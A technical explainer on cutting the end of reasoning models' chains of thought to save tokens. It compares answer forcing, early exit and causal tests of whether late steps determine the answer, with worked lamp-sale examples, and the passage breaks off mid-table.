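# Cutting the end of a chain of thought to save tokens: when the answer survives

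## What is being cut, and what would make the cut safe?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought or a trace, before it answers. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, puts the working for one problem at between a few hundred and tens of thousands of tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Reasoning models often keep writing after they could already give their final answer, so one way to save tokens is to remove the end of the trace, which is called truncation. The text before the cut is the prefix, and the text after it is the tail.

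A small example will serve throughout. A shop sells 48 lamps in April and half as many in May. How many does it sell in the two months together? Suppose a model writes four steps:

1. Half of 48 is 24, so the shop sold 24 lamps in May.
2. 48 + 24 = 72.
3. Check: 72 − 24 = 48, which matches April.
4. So the total is 72.

It then gives the answer, 72. Real traces are far longer and less tidy, but they also contain working, checks and restatements.

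### From the trace to the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each point the network takes in the question and everything written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, usually with some randomness. The new token joins the text and the cycle repeats. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, write the whole process as a product, here for a question *q*, reasoning steps *s*₁ to *s*_L and a final answer *o*:

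$$P(s_1,\dots,s_L,\,o \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}P(s_i\mid q,\,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\;\times\;P(o\mid q,\,s_1,\dots,s_L)$$

Each step depends on the question and on the steps before it, and the answer may depend on all of them. The formula doesn't specify how much the answer depends on any particular step. If someone cuts the lamp trace after step 2, the last factor becomes the probability of an answer given two steps and an instruction to stop, rather than given all four steps. The cut is harmless to the extent that these two probabilities agree.

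Most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In these models, one special token opens the reasoning and another, the end-of-thinking marker, closes it before the answer begins. The model normally generates the closing marker itself, like any other token, but a program that controls the text can also insert it. Most methods for cutting a trace short rely on inserting the marker this way.

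Every token takes time to generate, because the network has to run once for each and cannot begin the next until the current one exists. Tokens also cost money. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though users never see them, and these tokens take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work from. A token cap alone is a poor remedy, because a run can reach the cap before the answer begins, and the user then pays for the reasoning and gets nothing to read. Truncation also needs a way to get an answer from the reasoning that remains.

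### Answer forcing

The usual way to get an answer from a shortened chain of thought is answer forcing. A program takes the prefix, appends the end-of-thinking marker, usually adds a few words that lead into an answer, and lets the model finish. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a simple version called budget forcing, in which the program appends the marker and the words "Final Answer:" once the trace reaches its token limit. Han and colleagues instead insert a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it now has enough information.

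A model can be made to answer partway through a trace without ending the trace. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) open a side branch every 512 tokens. In each branch they close the thinking block and ask for an answer of at most 48 tokens, while the original trace continues unaffected. This gives them an answer for each point where the model might have stopped, which they can compare with the ordinary final answer.

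A forced answer does not necessarily mean that the truncated trace already contained the answer. If the lamp trace stops after step 1 and the model still answers 72, the model did the addition while producing the answer. The wording of the prompt also has some effect. Among truncated traces that yielded an answer both with and without their forcing prompt, Zhou and colleagues found that the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. They conclude that the prompt matters little. That seems fair for average accuracy, but a disagreement in one case out of seven is fairly large for anyone who wants the same answer on each problem.

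Inserting the end-of-thinking marker does not always stop the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through traces from four models, at points chosen by two published stopping methods. They then counted how often the model later produced a second marker, a sign that it had kept reasoning in what should have been its answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 23% to 34% of cases for QwQ-32B and 16% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rate stayed below 3% for Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, so model size alone does not explain the difference. In the 14-billion-parameter distillation, the text between the two markers tended to be longer when the early stop appeared to save more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67 over 168 cases).

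Newer models differ just as widely. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found signs of continued reasoning after nearly half of the early forced stops in Qwen3.5-4B and after almost none in gpt-oss-20b. Their detector partly relies on words such as "wait" and "hmm", so the figures are rough. When a model continues reasoning in its answer, a correct result does not show that the prefix was enough, and the cut saves fewer tokens than its position suggests. A tight limit on the answer, like the 48 tokens that Zhou and colleagues allow, leaves little room for this extra reasoning.

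### Cutting afterwards, stopping early, training on short traces

Discussions of "cutting the end" run together practices that save quite different things.

Cutting a finished trace does not recover the cost of writing it. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists short-context rates for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, of $50 per million output tokens, $10 per million input tokens, and $1 per million input tokens cached from an earlier request. At these rates, a 2,000-token tail costs 10 cents to write and 2 cents to reread, or 0.2 cents if it is cached. Deleting the tail afterward saves only the cost of later readings, some storage and, if the trace is to become training data, some training.

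Even these savings depend on the system. In the multi-step conversation that OpenAI's guide uses as its example, the system discards reasoning tokens after each step, which leaves no tail to re-read. According to Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns and the company bills it as input, so a shorter trace would save something on every turn. But Anthropic returns at most a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and it does not let users edit the reasoning blocks in the latest message or drop some of them. Users of such services can ask for less reasoning but cannot cut it at a chosen sentence, which is largely why the evidence on truncation comes from open-weight models.

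Cutting the tail saves output tokens only when the system stops during generation, which researchers call early exit. The stopping rule has to work from the prefix alone, because the tail does not exist yet. Checking whether to stop also uses tokens, so Nguyen and colleagues count four kinds against a stopping method: reasoning, final answer, probes of whether the model is ready, and temporary answers. The total can exceed what the model would use without early exit. One rule that Zhou and colleagues tried, a vote among forced answers at successive checkpoints, used 3,087 tokens per problem on their smallest model, compared with 2,808 when the trace ran in full.

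Much of what researchers know about early exit comes from finished traces. Nguyen and colleagues generate and store one full trace per problem, then reveal it piece by piece to each stopping method. Wherever a method would have stopped, they force an answer. This lets them compare many methods on identical text. If a method only monitors the trace without altering it, the replay reproduces the decisions it would make in a live system, given the same prefixes and readings.

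A developer can also train a model on shortened traces so that it learns to finish sooner. In the method of Han and colleagues, the model first writes full traces, then a program truncates them at a series of points and forces an answer at each. Training rewards correct answers, with more reward for those reached from shorter traces. Generating the long traces takes extra compute during training, but the shorter outputs make up for it over later use. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model became 46.3% shorter, and Han and colleagues report a 4.6% gain in accuracy. Because training changes the model, its short traces are not the beginnings of longer ones, and the only full-length traces available for comparison come from the original model.

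### What "safe" could mean

In the strictest everyday sense, a cut is safe if it is answer-preserving, meaning that the model gives the same answer to this problem after the cut as it gives after the full trace. If the full trace ends in a wrong answer of 70 lamps and the truncated one also gives 70, the cut has still preserved the answer. Nguyen and colleagues set a different standard for what they call a clean solution: the answer has to be correct, the total cost has to fall, and the model has to stop reasoning when told to. A cut that keeps a wrong answer fails their test, although the cut did not cause the mistake.

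Sampling complicates the comparison, since a model that picks tokens with some randomness may answer the same question differently on another run. One can then ask for the same distribution of answers over repeated runs. For a question *q* and a prefix *r*, this means that for every possible answer *a*

$$P(a\mid q,\,r,\,\text{stop now})=P(a\mid q,\,r,\,\text{continue})$$

A researcher can estimate the left side by forcing many answers from one prefix. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) includes a stopping rule that draws several answers after the end-of-thinking marker and counts the distinct ones. If every answer is 72, the model's present answer is steady. The right side is still unknown, because further reasoning might lead steadily to a different answer. Zhou and colleagues estimate both sides, but only for whether the answer is correct. From a point where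 the forced answer is right, they let the model continue four separate times.

Their results show why one full trace is an unreliable standard for judging a cut. At 12 of the points they studied, the model held a correct answer, but the original trace went on to end in a wrong one. New continuations from those points kept the correct answer 47.9% of the time. A cut at such a point therefore changes the answer relative to the original run, but does so only about half the time relative to another run from the same prefix.

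The loosest standard is the same average accuracy over a set of problems. A rule that meets it makes accuracy-preserving cuts. Most claims that truncation is harmless are claims of this sort, and they are compatible with a good deal of change underneath. Here are four invented problems:

| Problem | Right answer | After the full trace | After the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 72 | 72 | none |
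| B | 15 | 15 | 12 | right to wrong |
| C | 9 | 8 | 9 | wrong to right |
| D | 40 | 36 | 44 | wrong to another wrong answer |

Accuracy is two out of four in both columns, but three of the four answers have changed. Accuracy depends only on the difference between the numbers of B-type and C-type changes, and D-type changes do not affect it. Han and colleagues avoid some of this problem by reporting two rates, the share of correct answers that stay correct after truncation and the share of wrong answers that become correct. Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100, and a cut keeps 95% of the correct answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. The model loses four correct answers and gains four, so accuracy is still 80% even though eight problems have switched between right and wrong.

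There is good evidence from model compression, where engineers store a network's parameters at lower precision or remove some of them, that individual answers can change while accuracy barely moves. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls answers that change between correct and incorrect "flips", and found that they could reach 5% or more where accuracy moved by no more than 2 points. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different problems right. Truncation alters the text the model works from rather than the model itself, so these rates do not carry over, but accuracy can still stay the same while answers change, because answers that become correct offset those that become incorrect.

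A cut that preserves every answer also preserves accuracy, and one that preserves the distribution of answers on every problem preserves accuracy on average. But a cut can preserve accuracy while changing individual answers or their distributions. A matching answer on a single run doesn't show that the distributions match, since the match may be luck.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls a stop a premature exit when it gives a wrong answer and the full trace would have reached the right one. Problem B is a premature exit, but Problem D isn't, because the model would have got it wrong anyway. A company that wants a cheaper service of the same overall quality may accept some premature exits in exchange for repairs like Problem C. That trade doesn't help someone who has already checked the full model's answers and relies on that check.

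In the lamp example, truncation can remove step 4, steps 3 and 4, or everything after step 1. Removing only step 3 would be a different operation. Step 4 looks like the easiest to spare, since it repeats a number already given. Step 3 finds no mistake, so the answer on this run would probably be 72 without it. But if step 2 had slipped and given 62, the same check would give 38 instead of 48, and the model would have a chance to notice. Dropping the check could therefore preserve the answer in this trace and still change the distribution of answers over many runs. Step 2 contains the answer, but a model that can add 48 and 24 without writing anything down may not need it. We can't tell which steps are safe to cut by reading them, because the text does not show which ones the model used to arrive at 72.

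## How can we test whether the last steps cause the answer?

To test whether a step affects the answer, researchers intervene on the step and see whether the answer changes. They can delete the step and everything after it, insert an error into it, have the model regenerate the chain from that step onward, or leave the text intact but block the model's access to the step. A step can look essential under one intervention and useless under another.

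### Truncation with a forced answer

Before today's reasoning models arrived, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran truncation tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They cut each chain before its first sentence and then after each sentence in turn, and prompted the model to answer from the question and the sentences that remained. They measured how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain.

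They summarized each task by an area over the curve, which is 0 if every shortened chain gives the same answer as the full one and grows as more cuts change the answer. The area was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for the easier of two sets of school science questions. On AQuA, the shortened chains seldom gave the original answer until they reached the last two sentences. The chains averaged only four sentences, so the last two made up much of the reasoning and are hardly comparable with the last thousand tokens of a modern trace.

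On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model scored 42% without a chain of thought and 43% with one. Yet cutting the chains changed many of its answers, giving LogiQA the second-largest area of the eight tasks, 0.26. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing anything down. A cut that is harmless for one model may therefore be harmful for a weaker one reading the same text.

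Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the same intervention into a single score for a trace, which they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace after every token and record the probability that the model then gives its final answer *y*. For a trace of *T* tokens, let $p_k$ be that probability after the first *k* tokens and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Then

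$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes, here "the model answers *y*" and "it answers something else". JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average *M*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|M)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

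The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no outcome in common.

CIR was meant for studying reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's final answers and rewards the correct ones, regardless of the reasoning. After training Qwen2.5-3B this way on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, Yu and colleagues found that CIR had fallen on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR was below 0.15 and an outside model could rarely recover the answer from the reasoning alone, these models scored about 5 points higher on average than the ones that reasoned. On these tasks, a low CIR did identify reasoning that the model could do without.

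However, the average over the whole trace can mislead someone choosing where to cut. In an invented trace of 1,000 tokens, $p_k$ is 0.20 for the first 600 tokens and 0.98 from then on. Each of the first 600 terms is about 0.54 (to base 2) and the rest are 0, so CIR is about 0.33. That score is fairly high, even though the last 400 tokens have no effect on the forced answer.

The average can also be low when a particular cut is bad. Suppose $p_k$ is 0.98 everywhere except in a stretch of 50 tokens near the end, where a mistaken objection lowers it to 0.20. CIR is then less than 0.03, but a cut inside that stretch would usually give the wrong answer. Only a CIR of exactly 0 shows that no cut is bad, because the terms cannot be negative and so sum to 0 only if every term is 0. For any other value, we have to check the term for the cut we are considering.

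### Corrupting a step

A researcher can also make text wrong instead of deleting it. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a step and add a random amount between −3 and 3 to the numbers in it. If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then make the model answer immediately after the altered step, so later steps cannot affect the result, and measure the change in the probability of the answer that the full trace led to. Some researchers propose a cutting point using Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), a measure with a similar design.

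This test has an obvious weakness. If the earlier steps already make the answer clear, an error in one more step may change nothing, even though the model would have relied on that step had the earlier ones been less clear. So the researchers run the comparison twice, once with the preceding steps *C* intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well, which gives *C′*. Where *s* is the original step, *s′* its corrupted version and *y\** the answer after the full trace, their True-Thinking Score is

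$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

The notation omits the question because it is the same throughout. The left-hand difference measures whether the step is necessary, meaning that the answer gets worse when the step is wrong but its context is sound. The right-hand difference measures whether the step is sufficient, meaning that the intact step can move the model towards the answer even when its context is faulty. Because the formula takes absolute values, a step that misleads the model scores as highly as one that helps it.

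Zhao and colleagues call steps that score close to 0 decorative. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron3-Super. In traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on harder competition problems, the mean score was around 0.03 and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Some decorative steps were checks. In one trace, altering the numbers in a correct check of a trigonometric identity changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth.

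Decorative steps are scattered through a trace rather than collected at the end, where truncation would remove them. Low and high scores alternate, and later steps score higher on average. Part of that pattern may come from the measure itself. Lanham and colleagues observed that their model almost always stated its answer in the final sentences of its reasoning. Such a sentence will influence an answer forced straight after it, especially when the numbers in all the earlier steps have been altered, even if the model could have answered just as well without the sentence. So a high score on a closing restatement is weak evidence for keeping it.

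The scores have some practical value for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces on MATH preserved most of its accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly damaged it. The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 traces pruned by half, which shortened its reasoning on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 and left accuracy unchanged at 88%. That is a reduction of one third. The paper's abstract claims a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained. The deleted steps came from anywhere in the traces, so the result supports selective deletion more than cutting the end. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as a probe that may miss some causal routes.

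Lanham and colleagues had tried replacing one sentence of the chain with a mistaken version and letting the model rewrite the rest before answering. The area over the curve was larger than under truncation on all eight tasks, for example 0.52 against 0.44 on AQuA. An error that the model builds on can do more damage than an omission. Some of the difference may also come from the rewriting, since a resampled chain can end in a different answer even without an introduced error.

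### Resampling a step and everything after it

To resample a step, a program keeps the text before it and has the model regenerate the step and the rest of the trace many times. Researchers then examine the distribution of final answers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, start from definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A chain is sufficient to the extent that supplying it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one. A step is necessary to the extent that putting an incorrect step in its place, and letting the model go on from there, would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) combines the two conditions:

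$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(A_{S}=y,\;A_{S'}\neq y\big)$$

Here *y* is the correct answer, $A_S$ is the answer with the original chain, and $A_{S'}$ is the answer when the step has been replaced and the later steps regenerated. No single run can have both the original step and its replacement, so the joint probability is hard to observe. But if the original chain always leads to *y*, the condition on the left holds with certainty and the formula shrinks to

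$$\mathrm{PNS}=1-P\big(A_{S'}=y\big)$$

A researcher can estimate whether a step causes the answer by generating several replacement continuations and counting how many fail. The team uses another model to grade each continuation on its coherence, logic and answer, and requires the new text to differ in meaning from the old. The team then drops steps that score below a threshold.

In one set of experiments, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the replacements for traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. Pruning shortened the traces from 356 to 59 words on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.9%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, length fell from 743 to 201 words and accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%. Pruning removed a smaller share of the long traces on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's traces on the AIME, an American mathematics competition,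 shrank from 3,053 to 1,639 words, and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%. These gains call for caution because the pruning procedure takes the correct answer as an input, which a system solving a new problem doesn't have.

Training on the pruned traces avoids that objection. After training on 1,229 of them, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced its output on MATH-500 from 1,442 to 912 words, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%.

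If a step has a low PNS because nearly all the replacement continuations reach *y*, the model can do without that particular step as long as it can keep reasoning. It might still need to write something before answering, since the procedure never forces an answer from the prefix. "Sufficient" here describes the whole original chain.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared resampling with forced answers on the same traces. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations and, separately, 100 forced answers. To score a sentence $S_i$ by resampling, they used the divergence between two distributions of final answers:

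$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

The answers on the right come from runs that keep the sentence, and those on the left come from runs in which the model wrote another sentence $T_i$ in its place. We count a replacement run only if the new sentence differs enough in meaning. Without that filter, a sentence that the model rewrites in nearly the same words every time would look unimportant because the replacement hardly changed anything. For some sentences, however, fewer than ten runs pass the filter, which makes the estimate unstable.

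Calculations had the largest effect in the forced-answer test, while sentences that set a plan or turned back from an earlier idea had the largest effect in the resampling test. One trace shows why the results differed. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first pursued 20, which is wrong, and at sentence 13 began to convert the number to decimal instead. Continuations that included this sentence were far more likely to end in the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 does not reveal this effect, because the model did not finish the conversion until sentence 41.

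Checks appeared mostly in the second half of the traces and had lower scores under resampling, and sentences that stated the final answer had the lowest. These scores don't establish that the end of a trace can be cut, because Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only the sentences before a trace's convergence point, after which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Their averages therefore leave out the part after convergence, which truncation is supposed to remove.

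### Suppressing attention to a step

When a language model computes the next token, it combines information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. A researcher with access to the network can stop all later text from drawing on one sentence by setting attention to it to zero in every layer. The words of the trace stay the same, including the later steps.

Bogdan and colleagues mapped which sentences depend on which by measuring how much suppressing each one changed the model's probabilities for the tokens of each later sentence. The resulting scores correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but only weakly, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because suppression isolates a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes its effects through other sentences. In the trace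 about binary digits, suppression linked the model's decision to recheck 20 with a much later sentence explaining why 20 was wrong.

The method has two drawbacks for decisions about cutting. The model has never worked with part of its own text blocked out, so it may behave strangely for that reason alone, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Also, the model wrote the later steps with full access to the suppressed one, so they may repeat its content. If they do, the answer will survive the suppression, but that won't show that the content was unnecessary.

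### Four verdicts on one check

The tests give different results for step 3 of the lamp trace, which checks that 72 − 24 = 48. The probabilities below are invented.

| Intervention | What happens to the trace | Probability of 72 before the change | Probability of 72 after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Steps 3 and 4 go, and the model answers from steps 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Corruption | Step 3 becomes "70 − 26 = 45, which matches April", and the model answers at once | 0.98 | 0.70 |
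| Resampling | The model writes a new step 3 and carries on to an answer | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Attention suppression | Step 4 and the answer cannot draw on step 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The check looks important when it is corrupted. An error in the check casts doubt on a correct sum, and the probability of 72 falls by 0.28. Suppose that when steps 1 and 2 also contain errors, the original check raises the probability of 72 from 0.05 to 0.30. The True-Thinking Score is then the average of 0.28 and 0.25, or 0.265, which is more than fifty times the level at which Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative. The other three tests show almost no effect, for different reasons. After truncation, the model copies the 72 from step 2. Under resampling, it usually writes another check or states the total. When attention is suppressed, step 4 still contains the number.

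The choice of measurement matters as much as the choice of intervention. If the researcher measures the wording of step 4, as Bogdan and colleagues did with later sentences, suppression may have a sizeable effect even though the answer stays the same. For instance, the probability that step 4 opens with "So" might fall from 0.80 to 0.35 because the model no longer has a successful check to draw a conclusion from.

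All of this assumes that step 2 was right. Suppose it had given 62 instead. Forcing an answer there might produce 72 only 5% of the time, while letting the model continue to its check might raise that to 60%. Truncation would then cause a large loss. Its effect depends on the prefix, so someone who tests only successful traces will wrongly conclude that checks do nothing.

### Why truncation fits the pruning decision

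Truncation with a forced answer deletes the end of a trace and asks the model for an answer. Someone shortening a trace to save tokens would do the same, so the results of this test apply to that use more directly than those of other tests.

The other interventions test related but different effects. Corruption leaves a false statement in the model's context, whereas a cut removes the text. The false statement may have a larger effect than a cut, as with the lamps, or a smaller one, if the model detects the error and ignores it. Resampling replaces the last steps with different ones, which shows whether the exact wording or route mattered but gives the model as much room to reason as before. Attention suppression keeps the later steps, which a real cut would remove.

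Scores for single steps can't be added up to get a score for the tail, because the importance of a step can depend on which others remain. If two sentences state the same result, for example, either can be deleted as long as the other stays. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, delete a finished chain one token at a time, always choosing the token whose loss least reduces the model's probability for the text. Because of this dependence, they rescore all the remaining tokens after every deletion. They do not offer the resulting ranks as causal explanations. Truncation removes the whole tail at once, so it measures the joint effect of the steps directly.

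Forcing an answer interrupts a model that would have kept writing. That is a fair objection to using the test to study how models reason, and the binary-digit trace supports it. But pruning also interrupts the model, so the interruption belongs in a test of pruning. At sentence 13, the forced answer correctly shows that it is too early to stop, however good the plan is. The test must use the same prompt, end-of-thinking marker and answer length limit as the real procedure.

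Truncation explains less than the other methods. It can show that removing the last steps made no difference, but not why. When a cut does harm the answer, truncation doesn't show which of the removed sentences should have been kept. Resampling is still useful for finding out what the model would have answered if it had continued.

### How much do full runs disagree with each other?

Models sample their output with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so repeated runs on the same question can give different answers even when nothing is cut. The rate of these differences is the noise floor. A cut counts as changing answers only if they differ clearly more often than this after the cut.

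The floor set by chance disagreement between runs can be high. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, two independent runs differ in correctness with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 37.5% to 50% on the problems that Bogdan and colleagues selected, where *p* was between 0.25 and 0.75. They chose these problems because the outcomes varied, so the floor will be lower on most benchmarks. Even in a trace they would call converged, with 98% of continuations giving one answer, two continuations can still disagree up to about 4% of the time.

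For a cut, the right floor comes from continuations of the same prefix. Starting again from the question would mix in variation that the prefix has already settled. Let *F*(*a*) be the probability of answer *a* if the model continues, and *S*(*a*) its probability if the model stops now. Then

$$\text{two continuations disagree: }\;1-\sum_a F(a)^2 \qquad\quad \text{stopping and continuing disagree: }\;1-\sum_a S(a)\,F(a)$$

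A forced answer can differ from a full run even when the cut has no effect, because full runs also differ from one another. Suppose that continuing from some point in the lamp problem gives 72 in 90% of runs and 70 in the other 10%. Two continuations then disagree 18% of the time. If stopping at that point gives the same 90–10 split, a forced answer will also disagree with a continuation 18% of the time. A researcher who compared one forced answer with one full run on many such problems would wrongly report that the cut had changed nearly a fifth of the answers.

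Disagreement above the floor suggests that the cut has changed the distribution of answers, but disagreement at or below the floor doesn't prove that the distribution is unchanged. If stopping always gives 72, it disagrees with continuing only 10% of the time, below the 18% floor, even though the distribution has changed. It is safer to compare the distributions directly, for instance by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |*S*(*a*) − *F*(*a*)| over all answers. This distance is 0 for the matching split and 0.10 for the cut that always gives 72.

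These probabilities are estimates. With 100 samples, a true rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4. Reducing the latter to 1 point requires 1,800 samples on each side for a single prefix. Even sampling 100 continuations at every sentence of 20 traces, each 144 sentences long, takes about 288,000 runs. Researchers therefore pool results over many problems, which gives a more precise average but less information about any one cut.

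Estimates of divergences such as KL are biased upward. A divergence cannot be negative, so chance differences between two batches from the same distribution push the estimate above 0, and a step with no effect appears to have a small one. A simple control is to split the untouched continuations into two halves, compute the same measure between them, and credit a step or a tail with an effect only if its score is clearly larger.

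## Does the reasoning horizon show that the last 15–30% can go?

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) infer that the last 15–30% of the tokens in a chain of thought can be cut. They altered single steps in chains of thought and measured how far a model's confidence in the right answer fell. They call the step with the largest average fall the reasoning horizon, or *k\**. They report that it lies 70–85% of the way through a chain, and that the steps after it either have little effect on the answer or make it worse.

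Ye and colleagues suggest that developers find the horizon for each pairing of model and task and cut there, rather than make the same cut everywhere. The place of the cut would then depend on what the steps do, which they argue gives it a causal justification that a rule based on length lacks. They are somewhat cautious, and call the steps after the horizon a "theoretical pruning zone".

### Three models, three tasks and one false step

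The models were DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have between 6.7 and 9 billion parameters. Their developers had trained all three to follow instructions, but none is a reasoning model.

In the first task, Dyck-n, the model reads a string of nested brackets and supplies the next closing bracket, keeping count of the open ones in its chain of thought. In the second, PrOntoQA, it answers true-or-false questions about invented categories, such as whether Sam is a wumpus, by applying one rule at a time. The third, GSM8K, is a set of school arithmetic problems.

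For each task, the researchers took 100 samples and made up to five altered versions of each chain. In each version, they made one step false and cut everything after it. For example, they changed a bracket count from 2 to 1, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the result of 15 × 2 from 30 to 32. They discarded a version if the edit changed the length by more than two tokens or made the wording much less predictable to the model. They then compared the model's confidence in the right answer after the altered chain with its confidence after the full original chain.

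The models probably read prepared chains instead of writing their own. Ye and colleagues capped their output at 30 tokens on GSM8K and 10 on the other two tasks, which is too few for a chain of 8 to 16 steps. However, they also describe Gemma as "generating a complete CoT". A reasoning model's own trace, with its false starts and repeated checks, may be structured quite differently from a prepared chain.

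### From a margin to a horizon

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. If two tokens' logits differ by *d*, the token with the higher logit is $e^{d}$ times as likely as the other.

The measure behind the horizon is Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD). It starts from the gap between the best correct token and the best wrong one, divided by a constant *S*:

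$$\mathrm{LD}=\frac{\max_{y\in Y_{\text{correct}}}\ell(y)\;-\;\max_{y'\notin Y_{\text{correct}}}\ell(y')}{S},\qquad S=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(z_m)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the logit of token *y*, and $Y_{\text{correct}}$ contains every correct token, for instance the answer with and without a leading space. *S* is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the logits $z_m$ across the vocabulary at a chain's last token, averaged over *M* unaltered chains. LD is therefore a standardized margin for the right answer.

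NLDD is the percentage of this margin that disappears when a step is false and the rest of the chain is missing:

$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

The researchers average NLDD over all the chains altered at step *k*. The horizon is the step with the highest average, leaving out step 1, which they treat as the premise:

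$$k^{*}=\arg\max_{k>1}\;\overline{\mathrm{NLDD}}(k)$$

Take step 3 of the lamp trace, the check that 72 − 24 = 48, and suppose that 72 is a single token. After the full trace, 72 has a logit of 18 and the best wrong token has 10. If *S* is 2.5, the clean margin is 8/2.5, or 3.2. Now step 3 becomes "70 − 26 = 45, which matches April", step 4 disappears, and the two logits become 14 and 12. The margin is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and

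$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{3.2-0.8}{3.2}\times 100=75\%$$

The raw gaps give the same result, since (8 − 2)/8 is also 75%. *S* appears in both margins and cancels, so it doesn't affect the score. Ye and colleagues present it as their way of making models comparable, but dividing by each model's own clean margin does that.

In this example, the margin has shrunk by three quarters and the model still answers 72. If a model starts from the right answer and always picks the top token, its answer changes only when NLDD passes 100%. With sampling, a smaller loss can change the answer. Here the odds of 72 against the next most likely token have dropped from about 3,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so the model would pick the other token roughly 12% of the time if it chose only between those two.

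### Where the nine horizons fall

Ye and colleagues report one horizon for each model on each task. Each percentage below is that horizon divided by the number of steps they list for the task.

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (62.5%) | 6 (75%) |
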